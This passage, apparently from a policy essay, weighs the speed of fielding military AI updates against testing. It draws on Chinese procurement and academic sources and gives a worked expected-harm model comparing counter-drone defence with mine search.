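Supporters of faster fielding often argue that rivals won't hold back. Trump wrote in the memorandum that America's competitors deploy military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he cited no evidence.

China is trying to adopt military AI quickly. The Decoder reports that researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of public procurement requests from the Chinese armed forces. The requests cover AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. They are good evidence of what Chinese officers want to buy, but they don't show how well the systems work or how much testing the officers will demand before using them.

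In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown reviewed dozens of journal articles by Chinese defence experts. The experts expected AI to be central to future wars but saw serious obstacles for China, including poor military data, vulnerable networks and difficulties with testing. Many doubted that current systems were trustworthy enough. American testers have much the same worries, and the articles suggest that China isn't indifferent to reliability.

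The articles are weaker evidence about what China will do. All of them are more than two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. The scholars may also stress certain problems because their institutes want funding to solve them. In a crisis such as a war over Taiwan, commanders may ignore their warnings and act recklessly.

Even if a rival fields AI recklessly, that does not settle how much the United States should test. If China fields models that don't work, it will mostly hurt itself, though it will also endanger bystanders and risk an accidental war. The argument for matching China's speed is strong only if its lightly tested models work well. But then American models of similar quality would probably pass their tests, and the Navy would lose only the time spent testing. Chinese academics also follow American policy closely. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to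 Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of Trump's memorandum, appeared less than three weeks after he signed it. An American order to hurry could therefore give Chinese officers a reason to hurry too.

### Drones this week, mines this year

Whether to wait for a test depends on a few quantities that a navy can at least estimate. Suppose a test takes L weeks. The new version is probably better than the old one and prevents h units of harm a week, but with probability q it is actually worse and causes b extra units a week until somebody notices, which takes U weeks. The test would catch a share s of the bad versions. Then:

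gain from skipping the wait = (1 − q) × h × L

expected harm from skipping the test = q × s × b × U

In two invented cases, the test lasts four weeks, one new version in ten is bad, and the test catches 80% of the bad ones. In the first case, ten drones a week attack a ship. The old model lets 5% through, a good new version 2%, and a bad one 30%. In the second, vehicles searching for mines pass ten a week. The old model finds 90% of them, a good new version 95%, and a bad one 70%.

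| | Drone defence | Mine search |
|---|---|---|
| Harm a good version prevents each week (h) | 0.3 hits | 0.5 missed mines |
| Extra harm from a bad version each week (b) | 2.5 hits | 2 missed mines |
| Weeks until somebody notices (U) | 1 | 26 |
| Gain from skipping the wait | 1.08 hits | 1.8 missed mines |
| Expected harm from skipping the test | 0.2 hits | 4.16 missed mines |

The ship should use the new version immediately, and the mine-hunters should wait. Nearly all the difference comes from U, because a crew notices within days that more drones are getting through, but missed mines give no sign. In peacetime, when no drones are attacking, h is zero for the ship as well, so it gains nothing from using the new version early.

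This supports part of what Hegseth has done. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a November memo meant to shorten the long approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Drones attack often and the results are visible, so these weapons are about the best case for speed.

Rare disasters can reverse the answer. Suppose a bad version of the ship's model also has a 5% chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft before anyone notices the problem. Skipping the test then adds a one-in-250 chance of losing the aircraft (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05). This risk would outweigh the benefit only if losing the aircraft were worse than about 220 drone hits. Few captains would consider the loss of the aircraft alone that bad, but a government that might also lose its bases in the region could. The Pentagon should therefore test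 Gallego's argument with actual estimates.

The mine-hunters would do better to use the new version immediately and test it at the same time than to wait for the test or skip it. If the test catches a bad version after four weeks instead of 26, the expected harm falls from 4.16 missed mines to 0.64, well below the gain of 1.8. This works only if the vehicles still carry the old model, the Navy doesn't declare any channel clear until the test is over, and crews re-search every area a bad version covered. It doesn't work for a weapon that picks its own targets, because a second search can't undo an attack on an airliner.

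Most of these quantities are measurable, but neither side has published measurements. Supporters of speed could report how many hits or missed mines a faster update prevented, and supporters of caution could report how many faulty versions testing caught. The Senate committee's draft includes a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would supply some of the missing figures. The Navy could produce the rest by sending an update to half of its vehicles immediately and to the other half after testing, and running both halves past the same dummy mines.
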